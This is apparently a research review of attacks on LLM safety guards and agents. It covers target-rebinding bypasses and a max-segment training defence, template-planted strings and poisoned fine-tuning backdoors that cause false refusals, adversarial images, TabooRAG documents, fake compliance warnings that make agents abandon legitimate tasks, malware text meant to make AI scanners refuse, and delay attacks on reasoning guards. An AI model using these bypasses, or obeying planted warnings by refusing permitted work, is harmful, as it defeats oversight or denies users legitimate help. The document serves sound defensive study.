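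ShieldGemma behaves differently. One attack made it clear 83.3% of the items it had flagged when the decoy was harmless and 84.3% when the decoy was harmful, so the guard can't have been judging the decoy. The added structure seems to lower the guard's score whatever it contains. Plain instructions also had a noticeable effect on ShieldGemma, alone among the five guards, contradicting Kanwat's prediction that they would clear no more than 10% on any guard.

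Adding harmless text with no imitation task made Llama Guard 3 clear 41.2% of the items it had flagged, compared with 4.3% for Shieldstral. A good part of the effect on Llama Guard 3 therefore comes from giving too much weight to the end of the input. The low bypass rate with harmful decoys doesn't rule this out, because a guard that did this would also flag any message that ended in something harmful. Including the imitation task increases the share of items cleared by up to 59 percentage points over harmless text alone. But Llama Guard 3 is prompted to assess only the last user turn, so an attacker who adds what looks like a new turn is arguably getting the guard to follow its developer's instructions.

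Qwen3Guard was the hardest guard to rebind. Imitations in a generic style got it to clear at most 18.3% of the items it had flagged, and the attack worked reliably only when it copied the guard's whole task, including the policy and the list of categories. Such a copy is several times longer than the attacks on the other guards, so Kanwat tested harmless filler of the same length to see whether length alone explained the result. With the filler, Qwen3Guard cleared 4.7% of the items.

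Kanwat reported the attack to the makers of all five guards in October 2026. None had replied when the paper came out.

### Training the guard to score the worst part

Warnings and fences in the prompt failed, so Kanwat retrained the guard. The training is meant to keep a whole text from ever scoring lower than its most harmful part.

The method starts with a frozen copy of the original guard. Write $f_0(x)$ for the score that this copy gives to a text $x$ by itself. If the content $c$ consists of the segments $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the guard in training should learn to give it the score

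$$t=\max\{f_0(c),\,f_0(s_1),\,\dots,\,f_0(s_n)\}$$

Kanwat generates the attacks used in training, so it is clear where the request ends and the decoy begins. Suppose the frozen copy scores a harmful request at 0.97 and the decoy at 0.02, and scores the combination at 0.05 because the attack works. The highest of the three numbers is 0.97, and this becomes the target. The guard in training then reads the combination and gives it a score $p$. Training adjusts the guard to reduce the loss

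$$L=-\big[t\log p+(1-t)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where $t$ is the target. If the guard still gives 0.05, the loss is about 2.9. If it gives 0.97, the loss is about 0.13, the lowest possible value for this target. An ordinary message without an attack has no segments apart from itself, so its target is simply the score that the original guard gave it. After training, the guard reads each message once, as before, and nobody has to work out where an attack begins.

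The formula includes the score of the whole text because some text is harmful only when its parts are read together. In *Prompt Overflow*, for example, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) spread a harmful instruction across a very long prompt so that no single stretch looked suspicious. Including the whole-text score preserves the original guard's ability to detect such harm but does not improve it.

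Training the guard on the maximum score over all segments helps it catch harmful text that comes after an imitation task. In the usual attack, the harmful part is always the request, so a simpler alternative is to train the guard to give the score of the original message and disregard the rest. Kanwat tried this, and the guard learned to ignore the text after it reached an imitation task. When a message had a harmless opening, then an imitation task, then harmful text, this guard flagged it only 0.8% of the time. The guard trained on the maximum flagged all such messages, or 95.5% to 98.7% when the harmful text was new to it. Standard adversarial training, which uses the same examples with plain "harmful" and "harmless" labels, produced a guard that flagged about 8%.

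The training set contained 5,000 items, each included once in its original form and twice with added text, which was nearly always an attack. It also contained 1,250 harmless but highly structured texts, such as forms, chat logs and FAQs, so that the guard would not learn to flag text for its structure alone.

Kanwat then tested Shieldstral with types of attack, decoys and imitation questions absent from training. The original guard had a bypass rate of 75.0%, while two separately trained versions had rates of 0.8% and 1.6%.

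Kanwat also wrapped the content in two reserved tokens, which user text cannot produce, to show the guard where the content begins and ends. This had no effect without training (the bypass rate was 76.8%), because the model had never learned what the tokens meant. Even after training, the tokens changed the bypass rate by less than one percentage point.

None of this makes Shieldstral better at recognising harm when there is no attack. In a sample of such text, the original version caught 47.1% of the harmful items, and the trained versions caught 46.4% and 46.7%.

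### Why a 1% bypass rate and 47 successes out of 50 are both true

Kanwat next gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and access to the trained guard's score. A search program repeatedly altered the attack, keeping the changes that lowered the score. The guard cleared 47 of 50 harmful requests.

The two results measure different things. The 0.8–1.6% is a share of attempts, each of which the researcher prepared without seeing the guard's response. The 47 out of 50 is a share of requests, and a request counts as a success if any of the many attempts on it succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 87% of the time.

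But repetition explains less than this calculation suggests, because attempts on the same request are far from independent. Kanwat also tried every form of attack on the benchmark's full list, several hundred per request, without using the score to choose the next one. This cleared only 4 of the 50 requests.

| Attack on the trained guard | Does the score guide the attack? | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
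| New attack types, always after the request | No | 0.8–1.6% of attempts |
| Every form in the full list, in several positions | No | 4 of 50 requests |
| Guided search with imitation tasks | Yes | 47 of 50 requests |
| Guided search with harmless text only | Yes | 26 of 50 requests |

The guided search succeeded partly because it used kinds of attacks that were rare in the training data. In 34 of its 47 successes, the imitation task came before the request. Only about 1.6% of the attacks in the training data had this order, and the test that produced the 0.8–1.6% figure had none. The search could also use 500 ordinary user prompts as decoys, and every successful attack used one of them instead of the benchmark's short decoy sentences. Kanwat's experiment can't separate the effect of the new order from that of the new decoys.

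The last row of the table is probably the most important for fixing the problem. In 26 of the 47 cases, the same search also found harmless text that made the guard clear the request without an imitation task. Some of the remaining failures are therefore not target rebinding. The guard's score shifts when certain harmless text surrounds a harmful request. Training against imitation tasks is unlikely to remove this weakness, which is greater in the original Shieldstral (35 of 50).

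GCG, the gradient-based search described earlier, got the guard to clear all 20 requests Kanwat tried it on. The reserved tokens did reduce the guided search's successes from 47 to 34, though this compares only two trained models.

So the defence works well against someone who copies a published attack and much less well against someone who can practise on the guard. Kanwat published the trained weights, so anyone could practise on that version. The study did not test the trained guard against a search that uses only its verdicts. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a simpler search against other guards. Against GPT-6 Astra, the search succeeded on 11 of 50 requests when it had the probabilities and on 14 of 50 when it had only the resulting decision, so hiding the probabilities may not help as much as one would hope.

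### What the defence costs in false alarms

The trained guard raised few additional false alarms on Shieldstral. Kanwat compared it with two defences that need no training. One flags any content containing text that resembles the guard's labels. The other splits the content at such text, scores each piece, and uses the highest score.

| Version of Shieldstral | Bypass rate | False alarms on ordinary text | On harmless text with a lot of structure | On harmless text with an imitation task |
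|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Trained | 0.8–1.6% | 5.2–5.3% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Splitting the content | 23.4% | 5.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Flagging label-like text | 23.2% | 5.9% | 58.6% | 87.5% |

Both untrained defences rely on a fixed list of English labels, and nearly all the attacks that got past them used labels in other languages. A longer list would catch those, but the rule that flags label-like text already blocks more than half of the harmless forms and chat logs.

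The trained guard's false alarms rose from 51.5% to between 52.0% and 54.3% on one set of harmless requests that guards often flag by mistake. Kanwat had set a limit of two percentage points for such increases, and one of the two trained versions exceeded it on this set. Every estimate for the version with reserved tokens was within its limit, but the uncertainty was larger than the limit. The data are compatible with no real loss of accuracy and also with a loss that a busy service would notice.

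False alarms rose much more on the other two guards that Kanwat trained. Llama Guard 3's bypass rate fell from 82.0% to 2.5%, but its false alarms on harmless text with an imitation task rose from 2.4% to 22.5%. Qwen3Guard's false alarms rose from 10.5% to 25.9%, and the benefit was small because most of the attacks in that test had already failed against it. Kanwat doesn't know why these two guards react so differently from Shieldstral. Few ordinary users will send harmless text with an imitation task, apart from developers who want help with their own moderation prompts.

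### The same attacks on different guards

Kanwat's attacks had to be adapted to each guard, so it is hard to say whether one guard is more robust than another. Li and colleagues compared guards more directly by sending the same attack text to eight systems under the same policy. Five were general-purpose language models acting as guards: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three models from the GLM series. Two were classifiers from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The last was TypeSafe AI's Jev, which returns probabilities for the possible answers to questions defined by the developer, rather than writing text.

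Plain instructions had as little effect here as in Kanwat's study. Telling the guard to ignore its question never got a request through that the systems normally blocked, and no other simple instruction or excuse worked on more than 6% of these requests. Some of these small effects may be noise, because the general-purpose models changed their decisions on roughly 5% to 9% of requests when given the identical text again.

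Other attacks used forged records claiming that an earlier check had already approved the content. In chatbot moderation, eight such forgeries got nothing past Jev and at most 9% of requests past GPT-6 Astra. In phishing detection, two similar forgeries made Jev clear 19% and 24% of the emails it had flagged, and combining them raised this to 29%. GPT-6 Astra let through 33% with the combination, and the three GLM models let through 8% to 11%.

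Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what the guard has to decide. In moderation, the guard can look for a named kind of harm in the text. No single feature makes an email phishing, so the guard has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together, and it may treat a note from an earlier filter as more evidence. This would explain why forged fields that gave a verdict on the email worked, while fields that only claimed authority, such as an administrator's approval, got no more than 5% of emails past Jev. But phishing was the only task of this type in the study, and Jev was also worse at it without any attack, catching 62% of the phishing emails compared with 77% to 81% for the GLM models.

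Jev's record on moderation doesn't show that it would resist target rebinding because, as Kanwat points out, none of the forgeries in this study gives the guard a second text to judge. On Shieldstral, forged verdicts were far weaker attacks than imitation tasks, so testing only forged verdicts would have made Shieldstral look reasonably safe.

It can be hard to say what counts as a bypass. Li and colleagues added a sentence to harmful requests, asking only for a general explanation of why someone might want such a thing. GPT-6 Astra then let through 56% of the requests it had blocked before, and Jev let through 9% of those it had blocked. An explanation of motives is often harmless, so GPT-6 Astra may have been right to let many of these messages through. Jev seems to have judged the harmful request inside the message, while GPT-6 Astra seems to have judged the answer that the message asked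 for. Jev was also stricter with harmless requests and wrongly flagged 27% of them, compared with 9% to 17% for the general-purpose models.

The largest effect in the study was on Llama Guard 3, a classifier built only for safety, which one might expect to be harder to fool than a general-purpose model. When a single sentence described the email as a training example, the guard cleared 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. The same sentence had no effect on Jev and got between 0% and 28% of flagged emails past the general-purpose models. Llama Guard 3 gave identical answers whenever the researchers repeated an input, so random variation does not explain the result. However, Meta designed Llama Guard for conversations with chatbots, not for email, and the guard caught only 52% of the phishing emails before the sentence was added.

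Prompt Guard 2, which Meta trained to detect injected instructions, reacted in the opposite way. When Li and colleagues added a similar sentence to texts that contained such instructions, it flagged 100% of them, up from 66%. Their explanation is that a model trained on injections treats any remark about the input as a sign of an attack.

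## Making the guard block legitimate requests

An attacker can make a guard flag legitimate users' harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested several ways to do this in a study they published in October 2024 and revised in April 2025.

### Getting text into someone else's request

No altered template makes the guard flag every harmless text, so the Michigan researchers measured how often each one worked. For a test set $U$ of harmless texts and an altered template $t'$, the success rate is

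$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}G(u\oplus t')$$

where $G$ is again 1 for a flag. At a success rate of 97%, only about 3 in 100 of the victim's requests get through.

Someone else sends the requests, so the attacker has to change either what the victim sends or the guard model that judges it. This gives four threat models. In the first two, the attacker uses white-box or black-box access to the guard to prepare text, then inserts it into the victim's template. In the third, they add bad examples to the data used to fine-tune the guard (train it further for a particular purpose), without accessing the victim's computer. The fourth is a backdoor, which requires access to both the fine-tuning data and the template.

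Needing access to the prompt template makes this attack harder to start than a jailbreak, which needs only a chat window, but the attack is still realistic. Zhang and colleagues examined AnythingLLM, a program for building LLM applications. Users can edit the applications' templates on a settings page or in local files. A public database of software flaws listed 46 in the program, most involving improper access to files. The researchers used AnythingLLM to build an application in which Llama Guard 3 checked maths questions for the chat model Llama 3. When they put their text in the template, almost every request failed.

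### Results on Llama Guard

To keep the planted text inconspicuous, the researchers start with an openly harmful sentence and run a search that gradually replaces and deletes parts of it. The search keeps versions that are shorter and less similar to the original but still make the guard flag harmless requests. The result is usually a few dozen characters that look like nonsense.

They prepared the text on one set of harmless requests and measured it on another. The requests included general questions, programming, maths, logic and reading comprehension. The table gives average success rates over 20 repetitions, depending on where the planted text sits:

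| Guard and access | End of the request | Start of the request | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, white-box | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2, white-box | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, white-box | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, black-box | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |

Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to attack than the one before. The difference was small when the text came last and reached 30 percentage points when its position was random. Perhaps a guard that is better at detecting harm anywhere in a message also reacts more to alarming fragments, but the study did not test this. The first two columns would matter most to a real attacker, since a template is fixed and the attacker can choose where the text goes.

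A list of forbidden words would not help much. When the search could use only English words, the text it found still made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of requests and averaged 30 characters. When the search also had to avoid a list of toxic words, the figures were 97.6% and 49 characters. The attack was less effective on long requests. It worked better on general questions, usually under 300 characters, than on logic and programming questions, which often had more than 1,000.

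The black-box test somewhat favored the attacker, because the search picked replacement words from a list of words that had come up often in the white-box search. An attacker who had never had white-box access to any guard would not have this list, and the study doesn't show how well they would do without it.

### GPT-4o, transfer and fine-tuning

The study also tests chat models with no separate guard, counting the model's own refusals. The black-box attack made GPT-3.5 refuse up to 52.7% of harmless requests and GPT-4o up to 15.5%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 85% for Llama Guard 3, because Llama Guard has to call every input safe or unsafe, while a chat model can ignore a few odd words and answer the question.

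Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects GPT-4o, because nonsense text has less effect on a model that works through a problem in steps. This is a guess, since they did not compare a model with and without reasoning. Unlike later reasoning models, GPT-4o also does not write out a long chain of thought before it answers.

Text that the researchers prepared on Llama Guard 3 also made other models block legitimate requests: 65.8% of them for Llama Guard 2, 54.8% for the chat model Vicuna, 27.8% for the first Llama Guard and 0.7% for GPT-4o. They conclude that the attack transfers better between models with similar architectures or training data. The results for Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4o fit this conclusion, but Vicuna and the first Llama Guard are both built on Llama 2, and the attack worked about twice as often on Vicuna. Vicuna was also the easiest target in the white-box tests,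 so its general weakness may explain its result better than its similarity to Llama Guard 3 does.

The researchers carried out the fine-tuning attacks through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In one, they submitted 10 examples of harmless requests being refused. Afterwards, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless test requests, and GPT-4o refused 2.3%. For the backdoor, they used 20 examples, with a polite, ordinary sentence as the trigger. When the sentence was present, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. The trigger may not account for all of the increase, because the backdoor also used twice as many examples. The sentence is more practical than the nonsense strings because hardly anyone who read it in a template would suspect it.

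These refusals again come from the protected model. The study did not fine-tune a separate guard on poisoned data, but an attacker who could do so might teach it this error or others.

### Why two defences ruined ordinary detection

Zhang and colleagues tried two defences that others had developed against jailbreaks. One randomly changes parts of the request to try to stop the attacker's text from working. The other adds text optimised to counteract the attack. Both reduced the attack's success rate, but never below 40%. On data with no attack, they also lowered the share of harmful requests that the guard caught to less than 30% and raised the false alarm rate above 10%.

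If a service received 100,000 messages and 100 were harmful, a guard with those error rates would stop fewer than 30 of the harmful ones and block about 10,000 legitimate ones. The defence would itself cause much of the disruption the attacker wanted.

The researchers do not explain the damage in detail, but a plausible reason is that random changes break both the attacker's text and the words the guard uses to recognise real harm. Added text that pushes the guard towards "safe" may also make it miss real harm, because the push must be strong enough to outweigh the planted string and is just as strong when the user's own request is dangerous.

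A better remedy for this attack is to restore a clean copy of the template, without changing the guard. The planted text sits in a template file on the user's side, where the user or the software can inspect it. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the template by hand when many requests suddenly fail. This remedy does not work if the planted text arrives in new material each time, such as a web page or an uploaded picture.

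### One weakness, two directions

A few meaningless characters can change a guard's verdict because its training data is unbalanced, according to the security company HiddenLayer's report on EchoGram, an attack the company developed in early 2025. Developers often take their harmless examples from general training data for language models and their harmful ones from collections of jailbreaks and hacking contests. Some sequences of words or characters are much more common in one group than in the other for reasons unrelated to harm, and a guard can learn to treat them as evidence of whether a request is harmful.

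A simplified calculation shows how this can push a verdict either way. Suppose a phrase is 100 times as common in the harmful examples as in the harmless ones, and the guard multiplies the odds of harm by 100 whenever the phrase appears. A harmless message that would score 0.02 has odds of about 1 to 49. Adding the phrase raises the odds to about 2 to 1 and the score to 0.67, so a guard with a threshold of 0.5 flags the message. A phrase that is 100 times as common in the harmless examples has the opposite effect. A harmful message that would score 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, and the phrase reduces them to 0.09 to 1. The score falls to 0.08, and the guard lets the message through. Real guards don't apply such a simple rule, but an association in the training data can have a similar effect.

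HiddenLayer finds candidate sequences by comparing public datasets or searching the vocabulary of an open-weight guard. It then adds each candidate to 100 prompts and counts how many verdicts change. Pairs of sequences made the smallest Qwen3Guard clear harmful requests that it had not reliably cleared with single sequences, and they also affected the 4-billion-parameter version. To cause false alarms instead, HiddenLayer worked other sequences into natural-looking harmless sentences, which an open-source prompt-injection detector then flagged.

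The evidence is a set of examples, without success rates on a benchmark, and the examples of each direction come from different guards. If the explanation is right, developers who respond to missed harm by adding many harmful examples with a certain phrase may teach the guard to flag that phrase wherever it occurs. Adding harmless examples with the same phrase should reduce that risk, and Kanwat's training set for Shieldstral included harmless forms and chat logs for a similar reason.

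### Newer guards and harmless pictures

The Michigan results cover Llama Guard 3, older guards, and chat models that OpenAI has long since replaced. A newer paper, *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), tests false alarms using images. The attacker alters ordinary photographs and posts them online. When someone downloads one and uploads it to an image-editing service with a harmless request, the service's guard blocks the request. The attacker needs white-box access to the guard but doesn't have to break into anyone's computer, which was the hardest step of the Michigan attack.

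The attacker cannot know what the user will ask about the picture, so Shi and colleagues change the pixels to move the guard's internal representation of the picture towards those of many unsafe pictures. They call the changes imperceptible, citing sample pictures and an automatic measure of similarity. At the larger of two sizes of change, four guards flagged 76% to 86% of altered pictures paired with realistic requests that had not been used to prepare the attack.

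One of the four, ShieldVLM, writes out an analysis before giving its verdict. Its rates were the lowest, at 76% and 77% on the two collections of photographs, but only by a small margin. Reasoning did not protect it in the way the Michigan team suspected it had protected GPT-4o, although an attack on pixels may get around reasoning where odd words would not.

The attacker could also choose which violation the guard reported. On two of the guards, between 77% and 81% of the altered pictures received the intended label, such as violent crime or sexual content. If a service suspends accounts for serious violations, the victim may lose access to their account as well as the blocked request.

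Pictures prepared for one guard rarely worked on another, succeeding between 0.7% and 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues point out that this suits an attacker who wants to disrupt a competitor but not themselves. It also suggests a defence: checking a picture with a second guard that has a different image component before blocking it. An attacker who knew about both guards might be able to prepare a picture that works on both, which the study does not test. Simple image processing was less promising. When pictures were changed by the smaller amount, the attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision succeeded 78.4% of the time without processing, 71.2% after compression, 67.0% after blurring and 61.4% after smoothing.

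Without the alterations, the guards flagged almost none of the photographs, partly because the researchers used only photographs that Llama Guard 3 Vision had cleared and replaced any request that caused a false alarm when paired with the unaltered photograph. False alarms are more common in ordinary traffic. Figures in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) imply that the text guard WildGuard blocks about 13% of ordinary harmless requests and 78% of harmless requests that researchers had selected for being hard. For Llama Guard 3, the corresponding rates are about 1% and 10%. Harmless text on an awkward subject may therefore be enough to make a guard like WildGuard block a request, without a specially crafted string.

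### When the model itself refuses

Third parties can also make a chat model that has no guard refuse harmless questions. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that look up documents and give them to a model along with the user's question. Its attack, TabooRAG, adds one document to a source that the public can edit. The document covers the same subject as the question and describes an invented danger, such as a court order that forbids anyone to disclose the answer, but it contains no instruction to refuse.

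On three sets of questions, TabooRAG made GPT-5.2 decline to answer 76%, 69% and 95% of the questions it could answer without the attack. Unlike text in a template, which can block a whole service, TabooRAG can block only chosen subjects, because the attacker needs a separate document for each question.

The document attack transfers between models far better than the Michigan strings. Documents prepared on the small model Llama 3 8B stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 83% of questions in one set, whereas strings from Llama Guard 3 worked on 0.7% of requests to GPT-4o. This is probably because the documents work through their meaning. Developers train their models to avoid much the same risks, so a story that makes one model refuse tends to make others refuse. A nonsense string or a pattern of pixels depends more on the peculiarities of one model. If that is right, meaningful text might also transfer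 better between guards, but neither study tested this.

One defence, rewording the user's question before the system searches for documents, reduced the attack's success from 69% to 44% on one set but changed little on the other two. Another, having the system recheck its refusals, barely helped on any of them, because the planted document gives a believable reason for refusing.

Agents have a similar weakness. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, put fake compliance warnings into documents and notes that agents read during legitimate work. With their normal instructions, three current models abandoned 10% to 28% of 51 tasks that they could otherwise complete. When instructed to put caution first, they abandoned 41% to 86%. Gemini 3 Flash went from the most resistant model, at 10%, to the least resistant, at 86%. With the cautious instructions, it still completed 96% of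 the tasks that had no fake warning, so a developer who tested only ordinary tasks would not have noticed the problem.

Xiao then told the agents to check a warning against official records or the material itself before obeying it, and labelled each piece of text with how much to trust its source. On 15 document tasks with fake warnings, two of the models completed every task and GPT-5.4 completed 73%, compared with 13% to 33% under the cautious instructions. On a second group of 16 tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. Xiao supplied the correct labels, which a real system would have to work out.

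Unlike most users, a system's operator can tell a guard's refusals from the model's own. Because a guard replaces the whole answer with a fixed message, Zhang, Guan and colleagues count exact copies of this message as blocks by the guard. They then use another model to identify refusals among the remaining answers. In one test with harmful requests, two guarded systems refused at similar rates, in 100 and 91 of 100 responses. The guard produced 99 of the refusals in the first system and none in the second, where the requests were in images that the guard could not read. An operator could run the same count on harmless requests to find out whether to repair the guard or the model.

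### Malware written for a scanner's guard

Attackers have begun to use refusals outside the laboratory. Many companies ask a language model to check unfamiliar code before they install it. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, June 2026) described a new version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The malicious file began with a passage in plain English that resembled classified documents about weapons. The passage was meant to make the scanner refuse to read the file rather than classify it as safe.

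*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a technical analysis of a spyware file that has the forbidden text in a comment. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so the text doesn't affect how the spyware runs. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that the wider campaign had affected 473 package files on npm and its Python equivalent, PyPI, since 1 June. That number is for the whole campaign, not just files with this kind of text.

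Cohen, who works at the security company JFrog, gave the file to several AI services. Claude refused to analyse it in every setting he tried. Gemini refused when he used its API, but the Gemini chatbot caught the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen all read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden program.

He attributes the refusals to separate guards and has some direct evidence for this. In the blocked cases, he saw the model start to describe the suspicious code and the planted text before a refusal replaced the unfinished analysis. A model refusing on its own would probably not have begun the analysis. But this was an informal test of one file, and the makers of these services often change their guards.

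Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on what the guard is supposed to judge. The guard correctly detected text in the file that looked like forbidden weapons material. But the request was to check whether the file was dangerous, which is harmless and useful, so for the person running the scanner, the guard blocked legitimate work.

A state-linked group soon used the same trick. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Help Net Security, August 2026) reported a case that the security company ESET had discovered in Ukraine. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had put a request for help with a nuclear weapon into a comment in a script that installs further malware. ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker. ESET's account shows what the attackers intended but gives no evidence that a scanner in Ukraine actually stopped reading the script.

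Text aimed at AI scanners does not work reliably. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) examined 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 for the security group Cisco Talos. The best techniques moved the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This figure covers attempts to influence AI analysis in general, including false claims that a program is harmless and attempts to cause a refusal. The text also has to be readable for a language model to react to it, so a simple search can find it.

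### A test string that ended Claude sessions

An attacker could sometimes get a refusal without fooling anything. Anthropic published a fixed string of characters that made Claude's API behave as if a guard had stopped the answer. The string let developers test, without writing a harmful prompt, whether their applications could handle an interrupted response.

The string worked wherever it appeared in the text Claude received. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that an attacker could put it in a support ticket, a wiki page or the output of a tool. Many applications resend the whole conversation to the model with every new message, so a single copy could block all later messages until someone removed it. Frichette also lists malware that used the technique. In May 2026 his page recorded that Anthropic had changed the system and the string no longer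 had this effect.

The mistake here was to accept a test signal from untrusted text. The interface worked as documented, and neither the guard nor the model misclassified anything. This was much easier to fix than the other false alarms in this section, because Anthropic could disable one string without making any guard less sensitive to real harm.

Frichette's advice for applications also holds for other refusals. An application should recognise a refusal, remove the text that caused it before trying again, and have a fallback, such as a fixed rule or a person. It should also alert the operator when refusals suddenly increase.

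### How a false alarm lets malware through

A blocked answer inconveniences a chatbot user, but in a malware scanner it can have the same result as failing to detect the malware. Suppose a company's system is fail-open, meaning that it installs every package unless the scanner answers "malicious". If a guard blocks that answer, the system installs the malware even though the guard flagged the text.

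Cloudflare (2026) found a related problem when it tested seven language models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts, to which it added comments claiming that the code was harmless. With 1,000 or more comments, most models became more suspicious, but some of the strongest sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal, which an automatic system could not turn into a command to block the script. The models detected about 99% of scripts that consisted mostly of comments, but this figure excludes malformed answers. A fail-open scanner, which allows a script when it gets no valid answer, would have a lower detection rate because it would also let through the scripts that produced malformed answers.

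Making the scanner fail-closed solves this problem and creates another:

| What the system does after a refusal | Malware containing the planted text | A legitimate project containing the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Treats it as "nothing found" (fail-open) | Gets through | Gets through |
| Blocks the file (fail-closed) | Is stopped | Is blocked, possibly because an outsider contributed the text |
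| Sends the file to other checks | Depends on those checks | Is delayed, then probably accepted |

Cohen and ESET both recommend the third option. Cohen says that a refusal should count as no result, and that the file should then go to conventional analysis, an isolated test environment or a person. ESET advises that no single language model should be able to declare code safe, and that a missing answer should lead to further checks. The same rule would cover guards that are too slow to give a verdict. Zhou and colleagues showed that an attack can succeed by slowing the guard in this way, even if the guard never gives a wrong verdict.

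The other checks can be simple. The Shai-Hulud file ran a program during installation, although the package was supposed to contain only definitions, and it decoded and executed a large hidden block of text. Ordinary rules can detect both, regardless of the text about weapons in the opening comment. Cohen also suggests treating the planted text as a warning sign, because honest programmers have little reason to write messages to a malware scanner. Some projects do contain such text legitimately, such as collections of attack examples for testing guards, so it is a better reason to inspect a file more closely than to block it automatically.

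Two further recommendations are meant to prevent the refusal. Cloudflare suggests removing comments before the model sees the code. This takes little work and would have removed the planted text from the Ukrainian script, but an attacker could instead put the text in a part of the program that the scanner has to keep. Cohen advises marking the file clearly as material to analyse. This may help the model, but he notes that a guard checks the whole input. Such a guard may flag weapons material inside the markers as readily as outside them.

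Sending refusals to human reviewers also lets an attacker who can easily trigger false alarms fill the review queue with harmless files. HiddenLayer warns that security teams who see too many false alerts start to distrust the detector. Running the conventional checks first would keep most of those files out of the queue.

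## Making the guard too slow to use

An agent that waits for its guard's verdict before each action slows down when the guard does. Many agent guards write an analysis before giving a verdict, and the length of that analysis depends partly on web pages, files and messages that strangers can edit. In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that a third party can use such text to make the analysis many times longer. The attack works even if the guard reaches the right verdict, unlike the denial-of-service attack that Zhang and colleagues studied, which relies on false alarms.

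*OTora* describes a similar attack on the agent itself. The agent still completes its task correctly but uses far more reasoning or tool calls. An attack on the guard can do wider damage because several agents may share one guard.

### How planted text lengthens the analysis

A guard of this kind works from a prompt that contains a list of risk categories and instructions to assess each one, weigh the evidence and then give a verdict. The attacker adds text with extra headings that look like part of this prompt, so the guard fills them in one by one. In one example, about 800 characters of planted text produced an analysis of more than 50,000 characters.

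Kanwat's target rebinding also uses content that imitates the guard's task, but to change which text the guard judges rather than how much it writes. Shieldstral is vulnerable to rebinding but not to this kind of delay, because it produces only one token.

Imitation alone has a modest effect, with a planted scheme of only one section making the analysis 2.6 times as long as normal. Most of the remaining increase came from how much work the scheme required.

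The researchers also found signs that the guard gets stuck in a loop. In the longest analyses, it gave 9.6 times as much attention as usual to headings it had already written, and its uncertainty about each next token fell by about half. They conclude that the guard keeps attending to its own headings and generating similar text. Any repetitive text would probably show some of this, so the measurements are of limited use in explaining how the loop starts.

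### One slow check can hold up other agents

Amplification is the ratio $C(x')/C(x)$ from the earlier condition for a delay attack. It measures how many times as long a check takes under attack as it normally does. If a check normally takes 5 seconds and takes 150 seconds under attack, the amplification is 30.

Suppose four agents share a guard that handles one check at a time. Each agent normally spends 25 seconds preparing an action and 5 seconds waiting for the verdict. The first agent has read a poisoned web page, and its 150-second check starts at time 0. The other three submit ordinary actions after 10, 15 and 20 seconds.

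| Agent | Submits at | Check starts at | Waits before the check | Length of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (poisoned page) | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s | 150 s |
| Second | 10 s | 150 s | 140 s | 5 s |
| Third | 15 s | 155 s | 140 s | 5 s |
| Fourth | 20 s | 160 s | 140 s | 5 s |

The planted text never reached the three other agents, and their own checks have an amplification of 1. Even so, each waits 140 seconds for a 5-second check, a delay engineers call head-of-line blocking. In the first 150 seconds, the guard completes none of the 15 checks it would have completed for them without the attack.

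Zhou and colleagues measured the effect in a system where four worker agents took turns using one guard. One poisoned worker occupied the guard for more than 12 minutes. The other workers waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the system completed 23.3% less work. A guard that can process many checks at once would lose only part of its capacity to one slow check, so the damage depends a lot on how the operator runs the guard.

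### From one surrogate to seven other models

The attacker prepares the text on TS-Guard-8B, an open surrogate guard whose full output they can read. A search program, helped by a language model, repeatedly changes the text and keeps the versions that produce the longest analyses.

The researchers then tried the same text, unchanged, on other models. They count eight targets, but one is the surrogate, so they tested transfer to only seven. All seven are general-purpose models that they prompted to act as guards. On three collections of agent tasks, the analyses grew to between 13 and 63 times their normal length. The researchers describe this as an increase in tokens, but they counted characters. They compared each attacked input with a harmless one of the same length, so input length does not explain the longer analyses.

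The ratio can misrepresent the actual burden. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest amplification, 63.4, with an analysis of about 77,000 characters. Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 522,000 characters on the same tasks, but its amplification was only 26.3 because it already wrote nearly 20,000 without an attack. Many of the longest analyses were also loops that would have continued to the output limit, so their length partly depends on where the researchers set that limit.

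The attack did not depend on the exact wording of the guard's prompt. With two other published guard prompts, the same text still made three models' analyses more than 20 times as long.

### Why earlier methods barely slow a guard

Researchers already knew how to make language models waste computation. *OverThink* (2025) typically hides a hard puzzle in a document that the model reads, so that the model produces more reasoning tokens and costs more to use. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) uses short prompts, which made ten models produce about 19,000 reasoning tokens on average.

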